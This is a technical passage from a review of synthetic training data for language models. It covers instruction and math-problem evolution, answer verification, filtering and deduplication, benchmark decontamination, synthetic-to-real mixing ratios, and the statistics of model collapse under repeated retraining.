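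Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on the seed data, on data from Evol-Instruct and on data from their own method:

| Test and base model | Seed data | Evol-Instruct | Auto Evol-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | 56.9 | 63.2 | 70.7 |
| GSM8K, Mixtral-8x7B | 70.6 | 79.2 | 82.5 |
| HumanEval, CodeLlama-13B | 57.9 | 61.6 | 65.9 |
| HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 72.0 | 73.2 | 77.4 |
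| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10), Mistral-7B | 6.88 | 6.80 | 7.51 |

The gain was not universal. On AlpacaEval, another conversation test, Mistral-7B scored 86.7 with Evol-Instruct and 84.4 with the automatic method.

Finding the better prompt took 6,120 extra requests, which was 44% more for a set of 7,000 mathematics problems but only 6% more for 10,000 conversations. Scores on GSM8K rose for the first 12 revisions of the prompt and then fell quickly, possibly because the prompt had accumulated unnecessary instructions.

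### Rephrasing and reversing mathematics problems

Mathematics problems come with known answers, and most ways of making a problem harder also change its answer. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *MetaMath*, avoided this by changing problems only in ways that leave the new answer known. They had GPT-3.5 expand about 15,000 training problems from GSM8K and MATH into 395,000 examples of four kinds:

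- 155,000 new solutions to the original questions. They kept a solution only if it reached the known answer.
- 130,000 rephrased questions. They kept one only if GPT-3.5's answer to it matched the answer to the original.
- 55,000 reversed questions that state the old answer as a fact, such as "A 300 km trip at *x* km/h with a half-hour stop took 5.5 hours. What is *x*?"
- 55,000 reversed questions that keep the old question and add its answer, such as "How long does a 300 km trip at *x* km/h take with a half-hour stop? If the answer is 5.5, what is *x*?"

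The answer to both reversed questions is 300 / (5.5 − 0.5) = 60, the number that *x* replaced, so a program can check the answer. Reversing is less reliable when a problem involves rounding. If *x* people need three four-seat cars, *x* can be anything from 9 to 12, but the answer key would contain only the original number.

GPT-3.5 answered 76.3% of the rephrased questions correctly, close to its 80.7% on the originals, so most rephrasings kept their meaning. The check also removes good rephrasings that GPT-3.5 cannot solve, which biases the dataset towards easier problems.

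Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model on GSM8K data. Its score on the GSM8K test was 41.6% after training on the original problems, 59.6% with the new solutions and 64.4% with all four kinds of data. When the training data already included 80,000 new solutions, adding 20,000 more raised accuracy by 0.1 points. Adding 20,000 rephrased questions instead raised it by 0.4 points, and adding 20,000 reversed ones raised it by 2.3 or 2.6, depending on the form. Added questions helped more when they differed more from the existing data.

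A model trained on 7,473 solutions with wrong final answers scored 43.6%, slightly above the 41.6% from training on the original set of the same size, perhaps because many of the intermediate steps were right. Training on the same number of correct generated solutions gave 52.2%.

### A harder travel question, and a contradictory one

Reversing a problem changes what it asks for without adding much to it. A developer could instead evolve the travel question by having the driver cover the second 150 km 20% slower, at 48 km/h. The first half takes 150 / 60 = 2.5 hours, the stop takes 0.5 hours and the second half takes 150 / 48 = 3.125 hours, so the trip takes 6.125 hours. The new version makes it easy to add 20% to the time instead of taking 20% off the speed, which gives 3 hours for the second half and 6 hours in total.

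A second pass might add, "Including the stop, the driver averages 55 km/h." The problem is now contradictory, because a 300 km trip at that average takes 300 / 55 = 5.45 hours. A solver that uses the new sentence answers 5.45 hours, and one that ignores it answers 6.125.

This problem would probably pass Evol-Instruct's discard rules, because the new sentence adds information and a fluent worked answer would not contain "sorry". Solving the problem several times and comparing the answers can also fail, since every attempt may ignore the new sentence and give 6.125. Substituting the answer into each condition is a more reliable check. The average is 300 / 6.125 = 49.0 km/h, not 55, so the problem should be discarded.

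### Building the problem from its solution

Changing the solution first makes such contradictions less likely. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MathGenie*, the example that Tu and colleagues give for evolution, show how changing a question directly can break it. In their example, a rewritten shopping problem had some of the items costing more than the whole purchase. The solution to a problem contains the relationships between its numbers, so Lu and colleagues work backwards from it:

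1. A model alters a human-written solution by changing its numbers, replacing its objects or adding a step. For the travel problem, it might replace "300 / 60 = 5" with two halves, "150 / 60 = 2.5" and "150 / 48 = 3.125". It then alters the altered solutions again.
2. A second model, fine-tuned on the original problems with question and solution swapped, reads the new solution and writes a question to fit it.
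3. A third model solves the new question several times using text and code. If the answers differ, the pipeline drops the question. The model then writes a check for each solution, usually in code, and the pipeline drops the solutions that fail.

Because the third step solves the question afresh, an arithmetic slip in the altered solution does not have to become the answer. About 15,000 seed problems produced 170,000 examples. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on these and on data from other methods, and averaged its scores over five mathematics tests:

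| Way of making new questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Altered solution, then question | 72.0 |
| The same, without altering solutions repeatedly | 70.7 |
| Direct rewriting of the question | 70.6 |
| MetaMath's method | 70.0 |
| Direct rewriting with the solution shown | 69.5 |

The advantage over direct rewriting is small. On MATH's competition problems, 49.5% of the model's solutions were correct, compared with 64.5% of those that passed the verifier, so about a third of the accepted solutions were still wrong. Comparing repeated answers probably removes more of these errors.

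Newer systems apply the same idea to programming, where a solution can be checked by running it. *BenchEvolver* (2026) first makes a coding problem's solution harder, then derives the problem statement and tests from it. It aims for problems that are hard even for the model generating them, since otherwise evolution mostly passes a strong model's abilities on to a weaker one. *EvoSyn* (2025) keeps a problem only if it is solvable and its tests can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. For coding instructions with several requirements, *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution* (2026) uses a search procedure to ensure that a solution exists.

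In *Code2Math* (2026), agents that can run code evolve mathematics problems and check them. A separate judge confirmed that most of the accepted problems were solvable, from 74 of 90 to 98 of 98 depending on which model evolved them. Most models tested solved fewer of the evolved problems than of the originals, and their reasoning was longer. In *DéjàQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026), the model being trained evolves its own problems as it learns.

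### How many passes to run

More passes usually helped in the published tests. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned separate models on the roughly 52,000 instructions from each pass, and the average score rose with each of the four passes. Zeng and colleagues saw steady gains when they trained on the first pass, then the first two, then all three, though some of that gain may come from the mixed dataset growing each time. Neither experiment used enough passes to find a peak.

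A single larger step may work as well as several small ones. *Tag-Evol* (2025) rewrites the original instruction once, adding several knowledge tags that name concepts the new instruction must use. This method, used with different numbers of tags, beat step-by-step evolution at almost every dataset size. A single rewrite also avoids compounding errors. If each rewrite has a 5% chance of introducing an unnoticed fault, four rewrites leave 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% of the problems faulty.

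Even one round of evolution can help. *SAND-Math* (2025) gave a model a problem with its solution and difficulty rating, a relevant advanced theorem, and a concept from another field, and asked it for a harder problem that used them all. The average difficulty rose from 5.02 to 5.98 out of 10, and the average score of a model fine-tuned on the resulting data rose from 72.94 to 74.39.

Answer accuracy sets a practical limit on how hard the problems can be made. *RePro*, a 2026 paper on rewriting benchmark problems that shares its name with the web-rewriting method, tested existing rewriting methods on MATH problems at five difficulty levels. At every level, between 89% and 100% of the rewritten problems were well defined and feasible. But for two of the methods, the share with correct answers fell from about 90% at the two easiest levels to between 75% and 80% at the two hardest.

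Havrilla and colleagues conclude that an appropriate level of complexity helps a model on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. A sensible rule is to check a sample after each pass and stop when the answers become unreliable or the student gets nearly everything wrong. Keeping the easier versions preserves a range of difficulty. Xu and colleagues did this by mixing the seed instructions with those from every pass.

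### Which operations, seeds and models to use

Evol-Instruct chooses rewriting operations at random, regardless of what the instruction is about. *Tag-Evol* attributes Evol-Instruct's less stable gains to this. *Evolutionary Task Discovery* (2026) criticises rewriting by loose textual rules. It distinguishes between combining skills from different problems and making a single problem more complex, and adjusts both to the ability of the model being trained. For mathematics, Yu and colleagues' results favour operations that require a different kind of reasoning over those that only change the wording.

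The seed instructions influence the result even after several rounds of evolution. When Xu and colleagues replaced Alpaca's instructions with conversations that people had shared, the average score rose from 59.0 to 61.9, but the GSM8K score fell from 37.2 to 31.5. In a sample of Alpaca's instructions, 11.8% involved mathematics, compared with 4.3% of the conversations. Evolution made the existing mathematics harder but did not make up for the smaller share of mathematics in the seeds.

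The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models are better at rewriting examples. In Zeng and colleagues' test, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised the GSM8K score from 64.4 to 70.7, although the stronger model probably wrote better answers as well as better questions. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) separates rewriting from answering and finds that models of 7 or 8 billion parameters rewrite better than models of 70 or 72 billion from the same families. A developer can therefore try a small model for the questions while keeping a strong one for the answers.

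### How evolved problems go wrong

Zeng and colleagues examined the faults in 200 GSM8K problems that they had evolved with their starting prompt. One evolved problem priced chicken at both $3 and $2 per kilogram. Another listed the dogs that a professional walker takes out in a week and gave his earnings, but contained no question. Automatic checks can make such faults look rarer than they are. *EvolMathEval* (2025) reports that 99.3% of its evolved problems passed an automated logic check, well above the 82% that the outside judge confirmed for the weakest *Code2Math* system.

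Many rewrites are longer without being harder. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, a simple question about how many crackers a man ate in a week was changed so that he also stands on one foot, wears a blindfold and recites the alphabet backwards. Another rewrite included the answer in the question, which made the problem easier. *RIDE* (2025) uses a prompt that forbids extra sub-questions and requires a single answer, but allows irrelevant information to lower a model's accuracy. Training on such distractions can teach a model to ignore useless details, but it doesn't teach it more mathematics.

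Evolved problems also drift from their subject. For example, a question about a father's age turned into a description of how to calculate it from an undefined *X*. Drift matters most when a developer wants a fixed mix of subjects, because a series of rewrites can end far from the seed even if each one is reasonable. Comparing each version with the seed, rather than with the previous version, makes drift easier to notice.

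Finally, many evolved problems follow a few templates. In MetaMath's dataset, 110,000 of the 395,000 examples (28%) ask for the value of an unknown *x* in one of two fixed forms. When Yu and colleagues added about 47,000 solutions from another dataset built from GSM8K, the score fell, so adding similar material can do harm. Lu and colleagues got more varied wording by hiding the original question from the model that writes the new one. In-breadth rewriting widens the range of topics, but each new topic still comes from the same model, so the developer has to measure the variety of the finished set to know how much the rewriting added.

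## Filtering generated data and mixing it with human text

Distillation, rewriting, extraction and evolution all produce some items that are unsuitable for training. The developer removes these and decides how much of the remainder to mix with human text. Checks that need the fewest resources usually run first, so that the more demanding ones have fewer items to process.

### Format rules

A format rule is a short program that tests whether an item has the right parts. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) describes a pipeline that immediately drops solutions with unfinished reasoning or no final answer. Other rules detect stock phrases. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an open model family, the developers removed instructions that mentioned a date cutoff. Such examples were associated with models inventing cutoff dates and opening replies with "As an AI language model".

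The right format also depends on the training stage. In one test for *Olmo 3*, the mid-training data included the markers that separate the turns of a chat. The model learned to print these markers, so the scoring program could no longer find its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to 0. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.0.

Format rules don't check whether an answer is correct. A rule that requires working and a final answer would accept "300 / 60 = 6, plus the stop, so the trip takes 6.5 hours", even though 300 / 60 is 5.

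### Duplicates and near-duplicates

Both model outputs and the web pages that developers use as seeds contain repeated text. *Olmo 3* describes three steps of deduplication on 38.7 billion web documents. The first compared fingerprints of whole documents and removed 67% of them as exact copies. The second removed 23% of the rest as near-identical documents, such as one article under two different headers. The third deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, which made up 14% of the remaining text.

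Near-duplicate searches usually measure the overlap between two documents' sets of short word sequences, $A$ and $B$:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long, so developers estimate $J$ with MinHash, which gives each word sequence a pseudo-random number and keeps the smallest number in each document. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability $J$, so the share of matches over many different numberings approximates $J$.

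The result depends heavily on the length of the text. The 15-word travel question contains 13 three-word sequences. Changing 300 km to 200 km alters three of them, so the two versions share 10 sequences out of 16 and $J$ is 0.63. The same change in a 300-word page leaves $J$ at 0.98. With a threshold of 0.75, which Olmo 3 used for academic papers, a filter would keep both questions but drop one of the pages, even if only the number mattered. A threshold chosen for long documents can therefore let through thousands of near-copies of one short problem.

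After removing accidental copies, developers often repeat good data on purpose. The Olmo 3 developers repeated the best web text up to seven times. Deduplicating first let them choose which documents to repeat.

### Running code and comparing answers

For mathematics and code, a verifier can compare the final answer with a key or run the program against tests. Let $a$ be the share of sampled answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers that the verifier passes and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it passes. Then

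$$\text{share kept} = at + (1-a)f, \qquad \text{share of kept answers that are right} = \frac{at}{at + (1-a)f}$$

Suppose 60% of the generated answers are right, and the verifier passes 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. It then keeps 0.57 + 0.04 = 61% of the answers, and 0.57 / 0.61 = 93% of those are right. The verifier might reject a right answer because it says "330 minutes" where the key has "5.5 hours". Some of the wrong answers it passes match an error in the key. Havrilla and colleagues also point out that comparing final answers ignores the steps before them.

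The filter also changes which questions the data contains. Suppose half of 10,000 answers are to easy questions, which the teacher gets right 90% of the time, and half are to hard ones, which it gets right 30% of the time. The teacher's overall accuracy is still 60%.

| Questions | Answers sampled | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share of kept answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
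| Easy | 5,000 | 4,275 | 50 | 99% |
| Hard | 5,000 | 1,425 | 350 | 80% |
| All | 10,000 | 5,700 | 400 | 93% |

Hard questions fall from 50% of the data to 29% but contain 350 of the 400 remaining errors. A developer who looks only at the overall 93% would miss both facts.

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found this effect in the part of MetaMath's data that consists of new solutions to MATH problems. The hardest of the five levels was the largest group in the original training set. After filtering, 51.1% of its questions had no correct solution left, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the examples. The remedy is to sample hard questions more often. Tong and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model that solved 90% of a set of MATH problems at least once when given more than 100 attempts at each. They built one dataset with up to 40 correct solutions per question and another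 with more for harder questions, up to 192. Models trained on these did significantly better than models trained on an ordinary filtered set of about the same size, 590,000 examples. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an example schedule that rises from 2 attempts to 10 and then 100 as questions get harder.

Extra sampling restores the balance between easy and hard questions, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate. In the example above, collecting as many answers to hard questions as to easy ones would take about 12,200 attempts at the hard questions, and the share of right answers in the whole set would drop from 93% to 90%.

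Without an answer key, developers can ask a model the same question several times and keep the most common answer. This removes most random mistakes but not those the model makes consistently. For some of OLMo 2's synthetic mathematics data, the developers kept an item only if at least three of five attempts gave the same answer. Suppose each attempt is right 60% of the time. If a wrong attempt is equally likely to give any of four wrong numbers, 72% of questions get a majority answer, and 95% of those answers are right. If all wrong attempts give the same number, every question gets a majority answer, but only 68% of those answers are right.

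Code has a similar problem, because a model often writes the tests as well as the program. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) calls the resulting limit on data quality a "verification ceiling" and cites an earlier comparison in which filtering with model-written tests brought no improvement. The paper found that accepting programs that fail some tests can help, because strict filters discard unusual but useful solutions. This worked only when the tests were detailed enough to separate nearly right programs from wrong ones.

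The evidence on whether answer checks improve the trained model is mixed. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) compared all of a teacher's recorded attempts at command-line tasks with only those that passed a verifier:

| Type of task | All attempts | Verified attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 56.0 (35,100 records) | 56.4 (25,400 records) |
| Harder | 53.2 (7,100 records) | 55.4 (3,500 records) |

Each score has a reported spread of 2 to 3 points, so the safest conclusion is that the smaller, verified sets were no worse and took less compute to train on. In *$S^3$-R1* (2026), which trains models to search for information and answer questions, leaving out verification made the model worse, apparently because some generated questions had no answer. Guha and colleagues found that verifying answers may hurt a 7-billion-parameter student but help a 32-billion-parameter one. They used no verification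 for their third dataset, which produced their best small student. The filter may not have helped the small student because the rejected solutions contained useful intermediate steps, as with the wrong solutions in the MetaMath test. The evidence is stronger for removing questions with no valid answer.

### Scoring with a reward model or a judge

Explanations, essays and conversations can't be checked against an answer key, so developers score them with another model. A reward model outputs a numerical score and is usually trained on rated or ranked examples. A judge is a general language model that grades an item against a list of criteria. Either can detect faults that a simple program cannot, such as a reply that addresses only half of a request.

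Both can also favour features that have little to do with correctness. Length, neat headings and a confident tone are easy to detect and often accompany good answers, whereas checking a solution requires working through the problem. The preference for length is strong enough that AlpacaEval 2 has a length-controlled score.

Suppose half the answers in a pool have 50 words and half have 250, and both groups are equally accurate. If the judge passes 20% of the short answers and 40% of the long ones, long answers make up two-thirds of the kept data, and the average length rises from 150 words to 183. A student trained on this data learns to write longer answers that are no more accurate.

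The criteria for selecting data can introduce a bias towards style. For the phi-4 model, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024, *Phi-4 Technical Report*) had GPT-4o grade answers on accuracy, style and detail. In some pairs they preferred the answer with the higher accuracy grade, and in others the one with the higher average grade. When they used the average, an answer graded 3 for accuracy, 5 for style and 5 for detail (average 4.3) would beat one graded 5, 3 and 2 (average 3.3). They used twice as many pairs chosen by accuracy (532,000) as by average (266,000), which limits the effect.

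Small classifiers can have a similar bias. The *Olmo 3* developers trained one to score web pages, using four datasets as examples of good text. Three of the four are largely chatbot conversations, so the classifier may favour human pages that read like chatbot answers.

Kessler and colleagues found that judges can behave erratically on unusual tasks, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* that many pipelines depend on scores with biases specific to the scoring model. A practical safeguard is to compare the average length, mix of subjects and share of hard questions before and after scoring. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* avoids one bias by keeping medium-length solutions, since very short ones may be incomplete and very long ones repetitive.

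### Removing benchmark questions

If test questions are in the training data, a high score may only show that the model memorised them. Most developers check for this by searching for runs of words that appear in both the training data and the tests. For Olmo 3, a program samples word sequences from each document at regular intervals. When it finds one that also occurs in a benchmark, it checks the surrounding text and removes the document if enough of that text matches. The first version failed on reading tests such as DROP, where short questions follow a long passage, so the developers then matched questions, answers and passages separately.

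Much of the contamination in Olmo 3's mid-training data came from older collections such as Flan, whose makers had put existing benchmarks into question templates. Some of these collections contained complete test sets. Removing the leaked data lowered scores on the reading tests DROP and SQuAD, but part of the decline may be because the developers also removed more than 60,000 legitimate DROP training examples. On GSM8K, the cleaned data gave a better score than the contaminated data, even though the contaminated data included the entire test set. The leaked questions were in a different format from the one the evaluation used.

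As with extracted pairs, searching for shared words misses reworded questions. Tu and colleagues note that comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, catches paraphrases but takes too much computation for very large datasets. They add that any method can also delete harmless data. Using a new exam avoids the problem, as when Abdin and colleagues tested phi-4 on American mathematics competitions held in November 2024, after they had collected all its training data.

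### Measuring diversity

Zhang and colleagues list several ways to measure variety. One is the average similarity between the embeddings of different items. Another is the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total number. This ratio falls as a text gets longer, so it is only fair to compare samples of equal size. A third is entropy, computed over short word sequences or over any other category that has a share $p_i$ of the data:

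$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If travel problems mention cars, buses, trains and ferries equally often, $H$ is 2 bits. If 70% mention cars and 10% mention each of the others, $H$ is 1.36 bits, the same as for about 2.6 equally common vehicles.

Like Self-Instruct's overlap filter, all three measures can count problems as varied when only the wording differs. Averages also change little when rare cases disappear. If one problem in a thousand mentions a cable car and the filter removes all of these, the entropy drops by only about 0.01 bits, although the student now has no example. Developers have to count rare categories directly to find such losses.

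A closer match to the test text also doesn't guarantee a better model. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared word frequencies in several training sets with those in their test text. Ordinary web text had the widest vocabulary and the closest match, but mixtures that included synthetic text produced better models.

### The best share in pretraining

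Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on mixtures of real web pages and synthetic text. A 7-billion-parameter model generated the synthetic text in three forms: web pages rewritten as clean prose, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbooks. The researchers measured the loss on human-written text.

Rewritten pages alone were no better than real ones, but a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds real text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster in long runs. Generated textbooks alone were clearly worse. They overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens when they made up one-third of the mixture, but stayed behind when they made up two-thirds. In a finer search, the best share of generated text was about 30% for clean prose. The best share for questions and answers fell from about 50% to 30% as models and datasets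 grew, while the best share for textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

The 30% figure is approximate because the search tested no share between 20% and 50%. The real text was also unfiltered, so generated text could replace some of it more easily than it could replace well-chosen pages.

Studies disagree about how the best share of synthetic data changes with model size. Kang and colleagues' extrapolations suggest that larger models benefit less from a high share. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on unfiltered synthetic data and found that larger models tolerate about twice the share for the same loss of quality. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the best share rose from about 12.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model to about 25% for a 6-billion one. That was the highest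 share tested, so the larger model's optimum may be higher. This study compared synthetic text with repeated real text, which brings diminishing returns, whereas Kang and colleagues compared it with fresh web pages. The best share therefore depends partly on how much unused real text a developer has.

### What happened when phi-4's developers used only synthetic data

Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic data alone, with more than 20 passes over each source, and another on equal parts of synthetic data and rewritten web pages. The table shows how their scores differ from those of phi-3-medium, an earlier model that had also trained on ordinary web pages. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

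| Training data | MATH | HumanEval (programming) | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | +4.9 | +12.1 | −14.8 |
| Half synthetic, half rewritten web pages | +8.1 | +13.3 | −7.7 |

Abdin and colleagues also report that models trained only on synthetic data hallucinated more, probably because they learned to answer fluently from data that contained fewer rare facts. Rewritten pages retain some of those facts, which fits the smaller drop in TriviaQA score in the second row. The comparison does not isolate the effect of synthetic versus real text, because the new models were also trained on newer synthetic data than phi-3 was.

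To choose the final mixture, the phi-4 team trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. A version with more synthetic text scored 0.8 points higher on average than the chosen mixture, but 3.0 points lower on TriviaQA. The team accepted the lower average to keep more knowledge, and found that the gap largely closed after fine-tuning. These results favour a larger synthetic share than those of Kang and colleagues, probably because many of phi-4's benchmarks test reasoning in question form, while loss on human text measures how well a model predicts everything people write.

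### Small trial runs

A full training run for every possible mixture would take too much compute, so the OLMo 2 developers used short runs that they called microanneals. In each one, they took a 7-billion-parameter model at the end of pretraining and trained it on a candidate dataset mixed with roughly the same amount of web text, while the learning rate fell to zero. Nineteen such runs used 130 billion tokens in total, less than three full mid-training runs of 50 billion each. The table shows accuracy on 200 GSM8K questions set aside for these decisions.

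| Data added | Share of web text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.5 |
| Mathematics, about 200 million tokens | 65% | 63.5 |
| The same mathematics with more web text | 88% | 61.0 |
| The same mathematics, repeated twice | 49% | 66.0 |
| The same mathematics, repeated four times | 49% | 65.0 |
| Generated problems with solutions as code | 48% | 25.0 |
| Those solutions rewritten in plain language | 52% | 65.5 |

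With 200 questions, a score near 65% has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The test is too small to distinguish two repetitions from four, but it clearly shows that a small amount of mathematics helps and that the form of the solutions matters.

The Olmo 3 developers added a control, an equally long run on web text alone, because further training can raise scores by itself. They ran 80 microanneals on 25 mathematical sources. They then combined the promising datasets in full 100-billion-token runs, because gains in one subject can lower scores in another. A mixture without question-answer and instruction data scored higher than the final mixture in mathematics (60.8 against 57.3) but lower on generative question answering (65.9 against 73.1). In trial runs of the five kinds of synthetic data in NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC, only the varied questions and answers were worth including, and the other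 four did worse than natural text.

Trial runs rely on the assumption that mixtures rank the same at larger scale, which Tu and colleagues call the stability hypothesis. Abdin and colleagues saw a strong correlation between 7- and 14-billion-parameter models when the mixtures were clearly different, but rankings of similar mixtures are less reliable.

### What recent open models used

| Model and stage | Total tokens | Synthetic share | Main other sources |
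|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4, pretraining (2024) | about 10 trillion | 55%, of which 15 points are rewritten web pages | 15% web, 20% code, 10% books, papers and forums |
| OLMo 2 7B, mid-training (2025) | 50 billion | about 21%, mostly generated mathematics | 47% web, 17% Flan |
| Olmo 3, pretraining (2025) | 5.9 trillion | none listed | 76% web, 14% academic papers, 7% code |
| Olmo 3, mid-training (2025) | 100 billion | about 57% | 27% web, 10% code, 5% academic papers |

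The shares are not fully comparable. Some of phi-4's code is also synthetic, and Olmo 3's share falls from 57% to about 52% without Flan, which people built from templates and existing benchmarks.

How often data is repeated matters as much as its percentage of the training mix. Generated text made up 40% of Phi-4's mix but came from only 290 billion unique tokens. Phi-4 trained on each of these almost 14 times, compared with about 1.2 times for its 1.3 trillion tokens of web text. The Olmo 3 developers kept question-answer and instruction data out of pretraining because there was too little of it to matter at that scale, and because its strong effect on test scores would have made other data sources harder to compare. Synthetic text made up only about 1% of the tokens across the two Olmo 3 stages in the table.

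## Why repeated retraining loses information

Filtering and mixing shape the training set for a single round, but small losses can add up over repeated rounds. The easiest case to analyse is one where each round uses only the newest synthetic data and the number of samples stays the same. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this case as unlikely in practice but useful as a worst case.

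### Three sources of error

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trace the loss to three kinds of error.

- Statistical approximation error comes from finite samples. A training set contains only some of what the previous model could have written, so it can miss rare items by chance. This is the main error, and it disappears as the sample size goes to infinity.
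- Functional expressivity error comes from limited model capacity. For example, a single bell curve can't represent data with two separate peaks, however many samples there are. If this were the only error, all the damage would occur in the first round, because the next model could copy the single bell curve exactly.
- Functional approximation error comes from imperfect training. Even with unlimited data and capacity, the training algorithm or the choice of loss can favour some solutions over others, and this can happen again in every round.

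An earlier version of the paper, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023), *The Curse of Recursion*, listed only finite samples and limited capacity.

To isolate the effect of finite samples, assume that each model learns perfectly, so that its probabilities equal the frequencies in its training data. The 2024 paper makes the same assumption for its discrete case and trains each model only on the newest samples. (A misprint originally described a different mix of data, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) fixed in *Author Correction*.)

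### Rare items disappear by chance

Suppose that one round's training set has 1,000 travel problems and exactly one involves a cable car. The model trained on them gives cable cars a probability of 0.001. When it writes 1,000 new problems, each has a 0.999 chance of involving some other vehicle, so the chance that none involves a cable car is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37. In general, an item of probability $p$ is absent from $n$ samples with probability

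$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

An item with probability $p = 1/n$ is absent from a sample of $n$ independent draws about 37% of the time. An item expected to appear three times is absent about 5% of the time, and one expected to appear ten times is absent about 0.005% of the time.

Riis (2026) proves in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that the expected share of a rare item stays the same from one round to the next. In the example, cable cars vanish in 37% of cases and appear at least twice in 26%, which keeps the average at one. But once they vanish, they can't return in later samples, because a model that has seen no cable cars gives them a probability of 0, while a model that has seen two can still lose both. For words sampled independently, the process is identical to Wright–Fisher drift, the standard model in genetics of how a finite population loses rare gene variants by chance.

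Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long an item lasts. If it occurred $c$ times in the original data, the chance that it is still present after $k$ rounds is at least $1 - e^{-c/k}$. A closer estimate for rare items is that they have disappeared with probability $e^{-c\,g_k}$, where $g_1 = 1$ and each later value is $g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}$. This gives the following chances that an item is gone:

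| Occurrences in the original data | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 14% |

An item that occurred ten times as often lasts about ten times as many rounds. Suresh and colleagues also repeatedly fitted n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, starting from Wikipedia text and generating a million tokens per round. The number of distinct words that survived closely matched their estimates.

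Repeated retraining takes a long time to erase words that occur thousands of times, but a large corpus also contains many names and facts that occur only once or twice. More than a third of the items that occur once disappear in the first round. For a developer who plans two or three rounds, the main risk is therefore losing these items.

It is also possible to estimate when the first item of any kind will vanish. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, give the probability that all items survive $t$ rounds as

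$$\prod_i \left(1 - e^{-2np_i/t}\right)$$

For a set of 100 items with a million samples per round, the formula predicts that the first item will be lost after 46.4 rounds on average, and simulations gave 45.6. This time grows in proportion to the number of samples. In another experiment, a small neural network was repeatedly trained on its own predictions of a sequence with 30 possible states, using 100,000 samples per round. The first state vanished after 310 rounds on average over 100 runs, and the spread of times closely matched the formula.

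### Diversity shrinks until one item remains

One way to measure the diversity of the whole distribution is the chance that two items drawn from it at random are different:

$$H = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

If travel problems mention four vehicles equally often, $H$ is 0.75. If they all mention cars, it is 0.

A short argument gives the rate of decline. Pick two items at random from a new training set of $n$ samples, allowing the same sample to come up twice. With probability $1/n$ both picks are the same sample, so they can't differ. Otherwise they are two independent draws from the previous model, which differ with probability $H_t$. Therefore

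$$E[H_{t+1}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)H_t, \qquad E[H_t] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t H_0$$

Seddik and colleagues prove an equivalent formula, and simulations in Gilestro's *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) matched it to within 0.5%. With $n = 1{,}000$, expected diversity halves in about 693 rounds, because 0.999⁶⁹³ ≈ 0.5.

After 10 rounds, expected diversity has fallen by only 1%, while an item that occurred once has an 84% chance of having disappeared. Like entropy, diversity depends mostly on common items, so a developer who tracks only diversity could miss the early loss of rare ones.

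For a language model, $n$ is the number of samples in a given context, not the size of the whole corpus. If a phrase occurs 20 times per round, the expected diversity of the next word halves in about 14 rounds, even if the corpus has billions of tokens. Seddik and colleagues therefore expect collapse in a single context to be fairly quick. But a neural network shares what it learns between similar contexts, so treating each context separately probably overstates the speed of collapse.

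The process stops only when a single item remains, because a model trained on identical samples can produce nothing else. From any other state there is some chance of reaching that point, so over enough rounds it is certain to happen. The expected share of each item never changes, and its final share must be 0 or 1, so item $i$ survives with probability $p_i$, its original share. If 70% of the original travel problems involve cars and 0.1% involve ferries, the data ends up with only cars in 70% of runs and only ferries in 0.1%.

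Seddik and colleagues put the expected time to reach this end point between order $n$ and order $n^2$ rounds. For two equally likely items and 100 samples, their limits are 100 and about 4,950 rounds. In their simulations, the actual time was close to the lower limit.

### When the average and the typical run disagree

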